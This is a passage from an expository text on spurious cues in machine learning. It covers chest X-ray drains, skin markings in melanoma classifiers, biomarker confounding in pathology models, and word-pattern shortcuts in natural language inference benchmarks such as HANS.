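Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall score mostly reflects treated patients. (If all three AUCs used the same negative images, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so the negative images presumably differed.) The untreated patients matter more, because their condition can kill them and a doctor may not know about it yet. Zech and colleagues had warned about this situation. In an emergency department, where new patients have no drain, such a network might classify a collapsed lung as healthy.

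Testing at another hospital would probably not have exposed the problem, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. Developers would have had to measure the model's performance on untreated patients separately, but the NIH labels do not record drains.

The network's reliance on drains probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected higher accuracy on cases with drains partly because these cases were more common and had more reliable labels. They did not run a counterfactual test, which would require removing the drains from the images. The AUC of 0.77 on cases without a drain is well above chance, so the network had learned to use something besides the drain.

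Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification when one label covers unmarked subgroups on which a model performs differently. A spurious cue is only one possible reason for the difference. They also examined a network that detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. These fractures were rare or hard to see, which is enough to explain why the network missed more of them, even without a misleading cue.

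### Finding the cues

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden subgroups. In one, which they used for hip fractures, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data. This gives reliable scores, but it misses any subgroup the expert did not think of, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. In another, an expert inspects the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. This needs less labelling but may miss rare subgroups, because it depends on someone seeing a pattern.

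The third way is to let an algorithm look for them. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the pneumothorax cases by the features the network computes just before its final prediction. Drains appeared in 17% of a cluster with many errors and 84% of one with few, so a doctor who looked at samples from both would probably have noticed the difference. The method needs no labels for drains, but it did not work as well on X-rays of bones and joints. A network was much better at detecting metal implants (AUC 0.98) than worn joints (0.76), yet the clusters hardly separated these cases. Delzer and Bender had similarly mixed results when they used SpRAy to group images by cue.

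All these methods start from a trained network, but researchers can also look for cues in the dataset itself by hiding the part of the image that should matter. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from X-rays and trained networks on what remained. The networks could still identify the source collection, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Such results are strong evidence that a dataset contains cues outside the lungs, but the test cannot detect a cue that also affects the lungs, such as a difference in sharpness.

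*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test for such cues. A "shortcut detective" is a network that responds to one possible cue, such as contrast. If it can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that cue. Detectives for sharpness and contrast detected both cues in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

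One of those three collections was BIMCV, the project that supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II. The results don't contradict each other, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different project, PadChest, and a set of positive images has no spurious correlation until someone combines it with negative ones. The detectives also check only for the cues they are built for, so a dataset could pass and still have telltale side markers.

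More recent research focuses on cues that no one has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the information developers have about their images. Its method, CAPRA, is meant to find relevant subgroups when records are missing or incomplete, so that developers can apply corrections such as group DRO. For collapsed lungs, someone would still have to recognise that a subgroup consists of patients without drains, and know that the model's accuracy matters most for these patients.

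## Cancer models that read skin markings and correlated biomarkers

Photographs of skin can contain traces of a doctor's judgement, just as a chest X-ray shows a drain because a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. To look for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier held against the skin. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before cutting it out. They also have more reason to lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, because melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles. Ink and rulers would therefore tend to appear more often beside melanomas in these photographs, although neither makes a mole malignant.

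### Photographing the same moles with and without ink

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a convolutional network already approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink from a gentian violet surgical marker. They then cropped the images by hand to remove the ink.

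The two columns of counts in the table are derived from the published percentages. Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network correctly classified as benign.

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

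Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Each mole was compared with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. The comparison is one of the cleanest counterfactual tests of a medical model, and it is much larger than the test by DeGrave and colleagues, who swapped markers between a few X-rays. Benign moles with ink beside them are bias-conflicting examples, and this network misclassified more than half of them.

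The AUC fell much less than the specificity, from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC measures only how well the scores rank melanomas above moles, and that ranking stayed mostly intact because every lesion in the second set had ink, which raised the scores of both. But a doctor who uses a fixed threshold would see many more moles score above it. The AUC might fall further in a clinic where only some lesions have ink, since a marked mole could then outrank an unmarked melanoma, but the study did not test such a mixture.

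Cropping reduced the false alarms to three, well below the 17 for images that never had ink, so removing the ink can't be the only reason cropping helped. Cropping also removes hair, skin and anything else near the edge, and it enlarges the lesion, as it enlarged the animals in the camera-trap pictures.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was common in the training set's melanoma images, but they did not count how often it appeared there. Their heat maps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. The test provides little evidence on whether a network might also miss a melanoma because it has no ink. The network missed only one of the 23 unmarked melanomas, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 79% to 99.2%.

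### Adding rulers digitally

A second experiment replaced the ink with scale bars, the printed rulers that show a lesion's size. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, took images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers. This left the rest of each image unchanged, whereas drawing on skin and photographing it again can change the lighting or the angle. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier made by the German company FotoFinder and trained on more than 150,000 images.

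Without a scale bar in the image, the classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles. Four of the six bars lowered this to between 0% and 43.9%. With one of these, the classifier labeled all 107 benign moles as melanomas. The bars did not significantly change the share of melanomas it detected. Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, in one case to 0.520. That is close to chance, so this bar not only raised the melanoma scores but also left the classifier barely able to rank melanomas above benign moles.

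The other two bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the classifier was not responding to rulers in general. It may have learned the look of particular rulers that appeared with melanomas in its training data. Alternatively, it may have made errors because the printed shapes were absent from its training data. Only the first explanation would be a spurious correlation, and the published results do not show which is correct.

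Both studies recommend keeping the markings out of images meant for a classifier, although the second allows scale bars if developers take specific measures against their effect. This is easy to do for new photographs but doesn't help with archived ones. FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro* page describes a heat map, available only in the online version, that colours the areas that contributed most to a score and can help a doctor see whether an artefact influenced it. The heat map does not show what the score would have been without the artefact. A doctor could check that more directly by cropping the picture or taking another one without the ruler.

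### Hiding the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered the lesion in stages to find out how much information skin datasets contain outside it. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, an international collection that supplies most research in this field, and 872 from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blackened the lesion but left its outline visible. Next they hid the outline with a black rectangle, since an irregular border is a sign of melanoma. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, which covers about 70% of the picture and hides the size of most lesions. They trained and tested a separate network on each version.

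In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table combines the two sets of results.

| What the network could see of the lesion | AUC on ISIC | AUC on ISIC, surroundings replaced | AUC on Atlas after training on ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
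| Only its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| A rectangle over it | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| A larger rectangle over it | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

A network still reached an AUC of 0.711 on images with the lesion, its border and most of the skin hidden. Completely black images gave 0.5, which is chance level. The AUC was similar, at 0.715, when the network was tested on the other collection. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share the same bias. If so, testing a network on one collection would not reveal a cue it had learned from the other.

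The third column suggests that some of the information came from the rectangles themselves. Once the average image has replaced the surroundings, pictures differ in almost nothing except the rectangle's position and size, yet the AUC was still 0.670 for the tight rectangle and 0.598 for the larger one. Lesion size is a legitimate clue in a clinic, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that photographers followed no common rule for magnification, so a lesion's size in a picture is an unreliable guide to its real size. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, also question the use of rectangles, because a lesion's shape is crucial to its diagnosis. Their objection has some force, since the rectangles were supposed to remove information but also supplied a little. Even so, replacing the surroundings of the larger rectangle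 lowered the AUC by about 0.11, so the visible skin and artefacts must have contributed too.

Bissoto and colleagues compared the network's AUC of 0.711 with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, and found it shocking that a network could beat doctors without seeing the lesion. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged 100 other images through an electronic questionnaire, while the network trained on images from the same source as its test. The choice of images can also change scores considerably. On the Atlas, a checklist that scores seven visible signs of melanoma reached 0.917, probably because the editors picked clear examples for teaching.

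These results also don't prove that an ordinary skin classifier ignores the lesion. A network given only the background has to use it, as with the X-rays from which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs. For the networks given the whole lesion, replacing the surroundings lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815. This drop better indicates how much they gained from the background, and some of that gain may be legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can help with a diagnosis.

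Bissoto and colleagues also gave neural networks maps of five patterns that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, such as pigment networks and streaks. Adding these maps to the full image did not improve the results. Neural networks that had only the maps did worse than those that saw only the skin around the lesion, even though the maps contained clinically relevant information. The maps' lack of detail may be part of the reason.

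### Many weak cues instead of one strong one

In the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues looked for the cues by labelling both collections by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and skin patches. Networks could detect all seven in the ISIC images, with AUCs from 0.853 to 0.982. But each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy, so no single cue in this dataset was as closely tied to the label as the water in Waterbirds or the token on an X-ray.

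Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. A network might combine many weak correlations into a strong one, or it might rely on differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see, like the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found in ordinary photographs. Bissoto's group considers the second explanation more likely. Either would make correction difficult. Even if someone could name all the cues, group DRO, for instance, would have to divide only 2,594 images among 256 groups, one for each combination of the seven artefacts and two labels.

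Learning Not to Learn is a method meant to stop a model from relying on image artefacts, such as skin markings. It attaches a small detector to the network for each artefact and reverses the training signal from the detectors, so that the network's shared layers carry less information about the artefacts. The method has been tested on "trap sets", in which the correlation between artefacts and malignancy in the training images is reversed in the test images.

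On the trap test, where the artefacts were most misleading, an uncorrected ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.447. This is worse than chance, as expected if the model relied on the artefacts. Learning Not to Learn raised the AUC to 0.514, still about chance, and replacing the background raised it to 0.624. On the dermoscopic images of the Atlas, which came from another source, Learning Not to Learn raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.760, while replacing the background lowered it slightly to 0.705. Hair and gel bubbles often lie on top of the lesion, which limits any method that only edits the background.

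### Predicting one biomarker from another

In cancer tissue, a cue can lie inside the tumour itself. Pathologists diagnose most cancers by staining a thin slice of tissue and looking at it under a microscope. To choose a treatment, doctors may also need to know the tumour's biomarkers, which are measurable traits such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratories test for these separately, but a network that could predict them from a scan of the stained slide would be faster and cheaper.

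One of these biomarkers is microsatellite instability (MSI). As *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* explains, MSI arises when a cell's system for repairing mismatched DNA fails and mutations accumulate in short repeated stretches called microsatellites. It is most common in colorectal cancer. MSI is visible in the tissue because tumours with it tend to contain many immune cells, produce mucus and have poorly developed structures. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a type of immunotherapy for solid tumours with MSI, which greatly increased demand for testing.

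Mutations in the BRAF gene, another biomarker, often occur in the same colorectal tumours as MSI. A network that has learned to recognise MSI can therefore predict many BRAF mutations without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. Earlier results are consistent with this. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared six network designs on colorectal cancer, tested them on a large group of external patients, and reported "clinical-grade" performance for MSI and BRAF but inadequate performance for three other genes. Another possible explanation is that BRAF mutations leave clearer traces in tissue than mutations in those three genes. The external test could not distinguish between the two explanations, because BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together in the new patients too.

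In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), Dawood, Minhas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. An ideal model predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue, while a confounded one also uses other mutations or the tumour's grade. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The researchers found that many genes tended to mutate together, while others rarely did.

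### How subgroup testing exposes the cue

A made-up example shows how one can tell the two kinds of model apart. Suppose that 1,000 patients with colorectal cancer have tumours of these types:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 80 | 70 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 |

Imagine a network that recognises MSI perfectly, knows nothing about BRAF, and ranks every tumour with MSI above every tumour without it. The formula for ranking patients by hospital applies here as well. Now $p$ is the share of BRAF-mutated tumours that have MSI, $80/120 = 0.67$, and $n$ is the share of the other tumours that do, $70/880 = 0.08$:

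$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + p - n}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.67 - 0.08}{2} \approx 0.79$$

That would look like useful skill at detecting BRAF mutations. But the network gives one score to all 150 tumours with MSI and another to all 850 without it, so its AUC within each group is 0.5. A network that had learned the effects of the mutation itself could also have an overall AUC of 0.79, but it would keep most of its skill within each group. The MSI rule misclassifies all 110 bias-conflicting examples, which are the 70 tumours with only MSI and the 40 with only the BRAF mutation.

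Dawood and colleagues applied this kind of test, called stratification, to real networks. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports that accuracy "fell substantially" within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. The Pathologist describes similar declines for networks that predict MSI in colorectal cancer, after the researchers separated patients by other linked molecular features, by grade or by the total number of mutations in the tumour. Neither account quantifies the declines, so they do not establish whether the networks fell to chance, like the one in the example, or still performed above it. A network whose AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.75 would still have learned something about its target.

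The researchers also used permutation testing, according to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*. Such tests generally shuffle labels at random many times to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. This helps because subgroups can be small. In the example, only 40 patients have a BRAF mutation without MSI, so their AUC would be imprecise.

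Reliance on MSI would also make a network's score depend on which patients a hospital treats. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, the share of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% across groups of patients. If the BRAF mutation rates with and without MSI stayed as in the example, the AUC of the MSI rule would be about 0.71 at 7% and 0.83 at 35%. A developer might mistake this difference for a change in the network's ability to predict BRAF mutations.

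### Comparison with the pathologist's grade

Pathologists already give many tumours a grade, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks. Dawood and colleagues compared their networks with simple models given only this grade. According to the university's account, the networks reached just over 80% accuracy on certain unnamed tasks, and the simple models reached about 75%. The Pathologist reports more cautiously that the simple models "sometimes" came close.

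A gap of about five points is small for a system that analyses an entire slide, but it doesn't prove that the networks relied on grade, because two methods can reach similar accuracy using different information. The decline in performance among patients with the same grade is better evidence, since grade can't help to rank them. Kim Branson, a co-author who heads AI at the drug company GSK, argues that a network that adds nothing to the pathologist's grade has only automated a shortcut.

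Skin classifiers that respond to ink have a similar weakness. Doctors mark lesions they already find suspicious, so the classifier's score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. In both cases, the score can agree well with the correct diagnosis and still give the doctor little new information.

### Accidental cues and biological ones

Ink appears in photographs of moles because doctors mark the skin first. They can photograph the mole before marking it, or crop the ink out afterwards, without losing any information about the disease. Microsatellite instability (MSI) can't be cropped out, because it is a property of the tumour and its signs are spread through the same tissue that might show the effects of a BRAF mutation. Collecting slides from more hospitals would not break the link between MSI and BRAF mutations either, just as a larger collection of boat photographs would still mostly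 show boats on water.

Whether MSI counts as a spurious cue depends on what the prediction is for, as Steinmann and colleagues argued about birds and their habitats. A researcher roughly estimating how common BRAF mutations are in an archive of slides may not care how the network gets its answer, but a doctor choosing a drug does. MSI can make a patient eligible for immunotherapy, while other drugs act on the mutated BRAF protein. In the example, the predictions would wrongly indicate a drug target in 70 patients and miss a real one in 40. Dawood and colleagues conclude that a model that can't separate the two biomarkers has no clinical value for this purpose, however high its overall AUC, because confusing them "would misguide treatment selection".

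According to the university, they consider such models potentially useful for research, for screening candidates in drug development, and for triage or additional decision support in the clinic. They oppose using the models in place of molecular tests. The safety of triage would depend on what happens to the patients the network doesn't flag. If a hospital used the MSI rule from the example to decide who should have a BRAF test first, the 150 flagged patients would include two thirds of those with the mutation, and the remaining third would get their results later. If the hospital tested only the flagged patients, it would miss that third.

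For future models, the researchers recommend methods that explicitly represent how biomarkers affect one another, routine subgroup tests, and comparisons with simple clinical predictors. Many single-target datasets may lack the laboratory results for other biomarkers that subgroup tests require. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* moves towards such methods by training one network to predict several biomarkers and then analysing how they interact. The network did better than single-target networks for some mutations. Joint training does not by itself stop a network from using the signs of MSI to predict BRAF, so a jointly trained network would also need subgroup tests.

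## Language inference models that judge sentences by word patterns

Spurious cues are easier to test for in language than in tissue, because researchers can change a single word in a sentence but can't remove the signs of MSI from a tumour and leave everything else in place. They have studied natural language inference (NLI) closely in this way. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

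Suppose the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails that at least three people are on the dock. It contradicts the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for her sticks, and it leaves open whether she is selling them to support her family.

This example comes from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. A later dataset, MultiNLI, was built the same way with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

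### The habits of crowd workers

People who write many hypotheses in a short time fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that workers often wrote an entailment by making the premise vaguer, for instance by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a descriptive detail. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or described the people in the picture as sleeping. Even the word "cat" was associated with contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

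Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. Some may come from the instructions given to SNLI's workers. In the sample they saw, two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors", and some puppies were said to be running "to catch a stick". Generalisations and added purposes like these are common in the data. Hypothesis length is also a cue. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI have nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

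None of this makes any single example wrong, since a sentence with "never" can be a valid contradiction. But outside the dataset, people often use the word in true statements.

### Hiding the first sentence

To measure how well these patterns predict the label, researchers trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier without the premise should do no better than the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that processes the words in order.

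| Dataset | Majority-class baseline | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The MultiNLI figures from Poliak and colleagues come from its development sets, because its test labels are not public.)

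The lower scores on MultiNLI suggest that including many genres weakens the cues but does not remove them. Testing on genres absent from the training data makes little difference, presumably because the same kind of worker wrote all the hypotheses. An external test on new topics would therefore not have exposed these cues.

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the baseline on six. On one of the six, which other researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that used both sentences had scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it gave every example the most common label. These four were also the smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer each, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn the cues in them.

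### Whether a model uses the cue

A high score without the premise shows that the dataset has a flaw, but as with the hidden lungs and skin lesions, it does not show that a model given the whole input uses that flaw. Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out whether models do by dividing each test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. On SNLI, the models scored between 92% and 94% on the easy part and between 69% and 73% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, they scored between 85% and 88% on the easy part and between 55% and 65% on the hard part.

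"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that the models rely heavily on artefacts, but its figures support a weaker claim. The hard examples are those the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. A model that used only the same cues would also get them all wrong, so models that score 70% on them must be making considerable use of the premise. Part of the gap between easy and hard scores may also have nothing to do with artefacts, because some easy examples contain simple, genuine inferences, such as inferring "animal" from "dog".

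Gururangan and colleagues mention those genuine inferences as a reason not to delete the easy examples from the training set. Another reason is that deletion can create a new cue. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would all be neutral or entailed, and a model could learn the opposite rule.

Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups, using the three labels and whether the hypothesis contained a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. The researchers kept half of the available data for validation and testing, far more than usual, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups.

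The model was BERT, a language model that learns from a large amount of ordinary text before being fine-tuned for a particular task. With standard training, it averaged 82.5% accuracy but reached only 65.7% on the worst group. As on Waterbirds, this weakness was not visible in training accuracy, which was at least 99.9% for every group. The gap of 17 points is much smaller than the gaps on Waterbirds (37) and CelebA (54), as one would expect when most hypotheses lack the cue.

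With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training stopped at the same point. Most of the shortfall therefore came from how the network learned, rather than from the sentences in that group being harder to judge. Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

### HANS and the word-overlap rules

Testing a model on the hypothesis alone cannot reveal a cue that depends on both sentences. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so every remaining word came from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found this in 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI and 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answered "entailment" for all of those pairs would be right about 96% of the time.

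In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to check whether models had learned such rules. They considered three rules, each a special case of the one before. The last column of the table shows how many MultiNLI training pairs fit each rule and how many contradict it.

| Rule: the premise implies... | Pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
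|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

The rules hold for between 89% and 95% of the pairs they apply to, and a model may learn less from the exceptions than one would expect from their number. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model can get those pairs right by predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

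HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each rule has ten templates, with 1,000 pairs from each, and the rule gives the right answer for five templates and the wrong answer for the other five. Half of the pairs are therefore entailments, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model could reject an implausible sentence such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. Neutral and contradiction both count as "non-entailment" because it was often unclear which of the two applied.

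BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its scores on HANS were as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The separate columns show that BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything, as a model following the rules would. Its average accuracy over the whole set, about 55%, is close to what guessing would produce. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every pair wrong. Three older networks did even worse overall, with accuracy between 1% and 11% where the rules fail.

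Here the objection about flawed datasets has much less force, because BERT saw both sentences and still gave the answers that the rules predict. One might reply that the sentences are so odd that nobody could judge them. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample to 95 online workers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97% right. The workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so whatever caused their mistakes, it was not the overlap rule. (The researchers had excluded another 105 workers who failed simple control questions, so the 76% describes people who were paying attention.)

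BERT could probably also tell subjects from objects, since it had done well in earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which require that distinction. McCoy and colleagues think that the information was in the network but that training on MultiNLI did little to make BERT use it for inference. Last-layer retraining led to a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

### Mirrored arguments

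A test can also pair every example with a near-identical one that has the opposite answer. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between the correct assumption, that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the assumption that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

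BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. Such a high score was surprising because the model had seen only 1,210 training examples and had no obvious source for the background knowledge that such arguments need. Niven and Kao found that in 64% of the examples, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the assumptions without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

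They attributed the remaining six points to the gains from adding the reason (four points) and the claim (two points) to the assumptions BERT was shown. This part of the argument is weak because it compares the best runs of separate experiments. In the median run, adding either one made BERT less accurate.

The mirrored test set is much more convincing. It adds a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. In one copy, the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the argument works only if all other search engines redirect to Google. Any rule that looks only at the assumptions chooses the same one for the original and the copy, so it is right exactly half the time. BERT, still trained on the original examples, averaged 50% on this set, and its best run reached 53%.

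"Not" was only one of the cues. In the original test set, choosing the assumption with "not" was right 52% of the time, which cannot explain a score of 71%. Other common words and phrases, such as "cannot", were also informative, and BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did. Balancing this one word would have left most of the problem in place, whereas the mirrored set cancels every cue in the assumptions without anyone listing them.

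Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these particular networks, but BERT might still be able to learn the task from a larger dataset without the cues.

### Counterexamples and larger models

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on the overlap rules is to add training examples that break them. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then scored nearly 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

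A network could do well on HANS by learning its templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the training data. The results were mixed. In one case BERT had seen passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis but none that did, and it then misclassified every passive premise that did. It had apparently replaced the old cue with a new one, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. The researchers also tested comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, which do not occur in HANS. The extra training raised accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

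Pretraining on more text improved robustness without any added examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
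| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, accuracy rose by less than five points on MultiNLI and by almost 15 on HANS. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few exceptions to the word-overlap pattern, but Tu and colleagues found that the models still needed those exceptions in MultiNLI. By their count, the training set has 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They ranked the non-entailments by word overlap and removed them from the top down. By the time they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

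Training for longer also helped. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the exceptions fell more slowly than the average loss, the same order of learning as on Coloured MNIST. A developer who followed the common practice of stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levelled off would have kept a model that relied more on the overlap rule.

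A model needs more exceptions when the correct rule is harder to learn. Tu and colleagues ran the same models on a test called PAWS, in which two questions contain the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and a version with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The training data contained 247 exceptions to the rule that questions with the same words have the same meaning. None of the models scored above 43%, and pretraining made little difference. When trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, where the sentences are longer and more complex. This fits the compression argument of Marty and colleagues, in which a longer rule needs more examples before it shortens the total description of the data.

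HANS covers only three rules and 30 templates, and its sentences read like grammar exercises. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that starts from ordinary examples instead. Someone who knows the task makes small edits to a test example, usually ones that change the correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. In the bamboo sticks example, the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money contradicts the premise. If the premise were edited to say she is giving the sticks away, the same hypothesis would follow from it. A model that bases its answer on the word "not" will give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong.

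Researchers can build a contrast set without knowing the cue beforehand, as with Niven and Kao's mirrored examples, but the results are less specific. A model that fails on HANS has probably followed one of three known rules. Failure on a contrast set shows only that the model missed a change that mattered, and someone must still work out why. Contrast sets also take skilled work, while a template can produce a thousand pairs at once.

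### Newer language models on HANS

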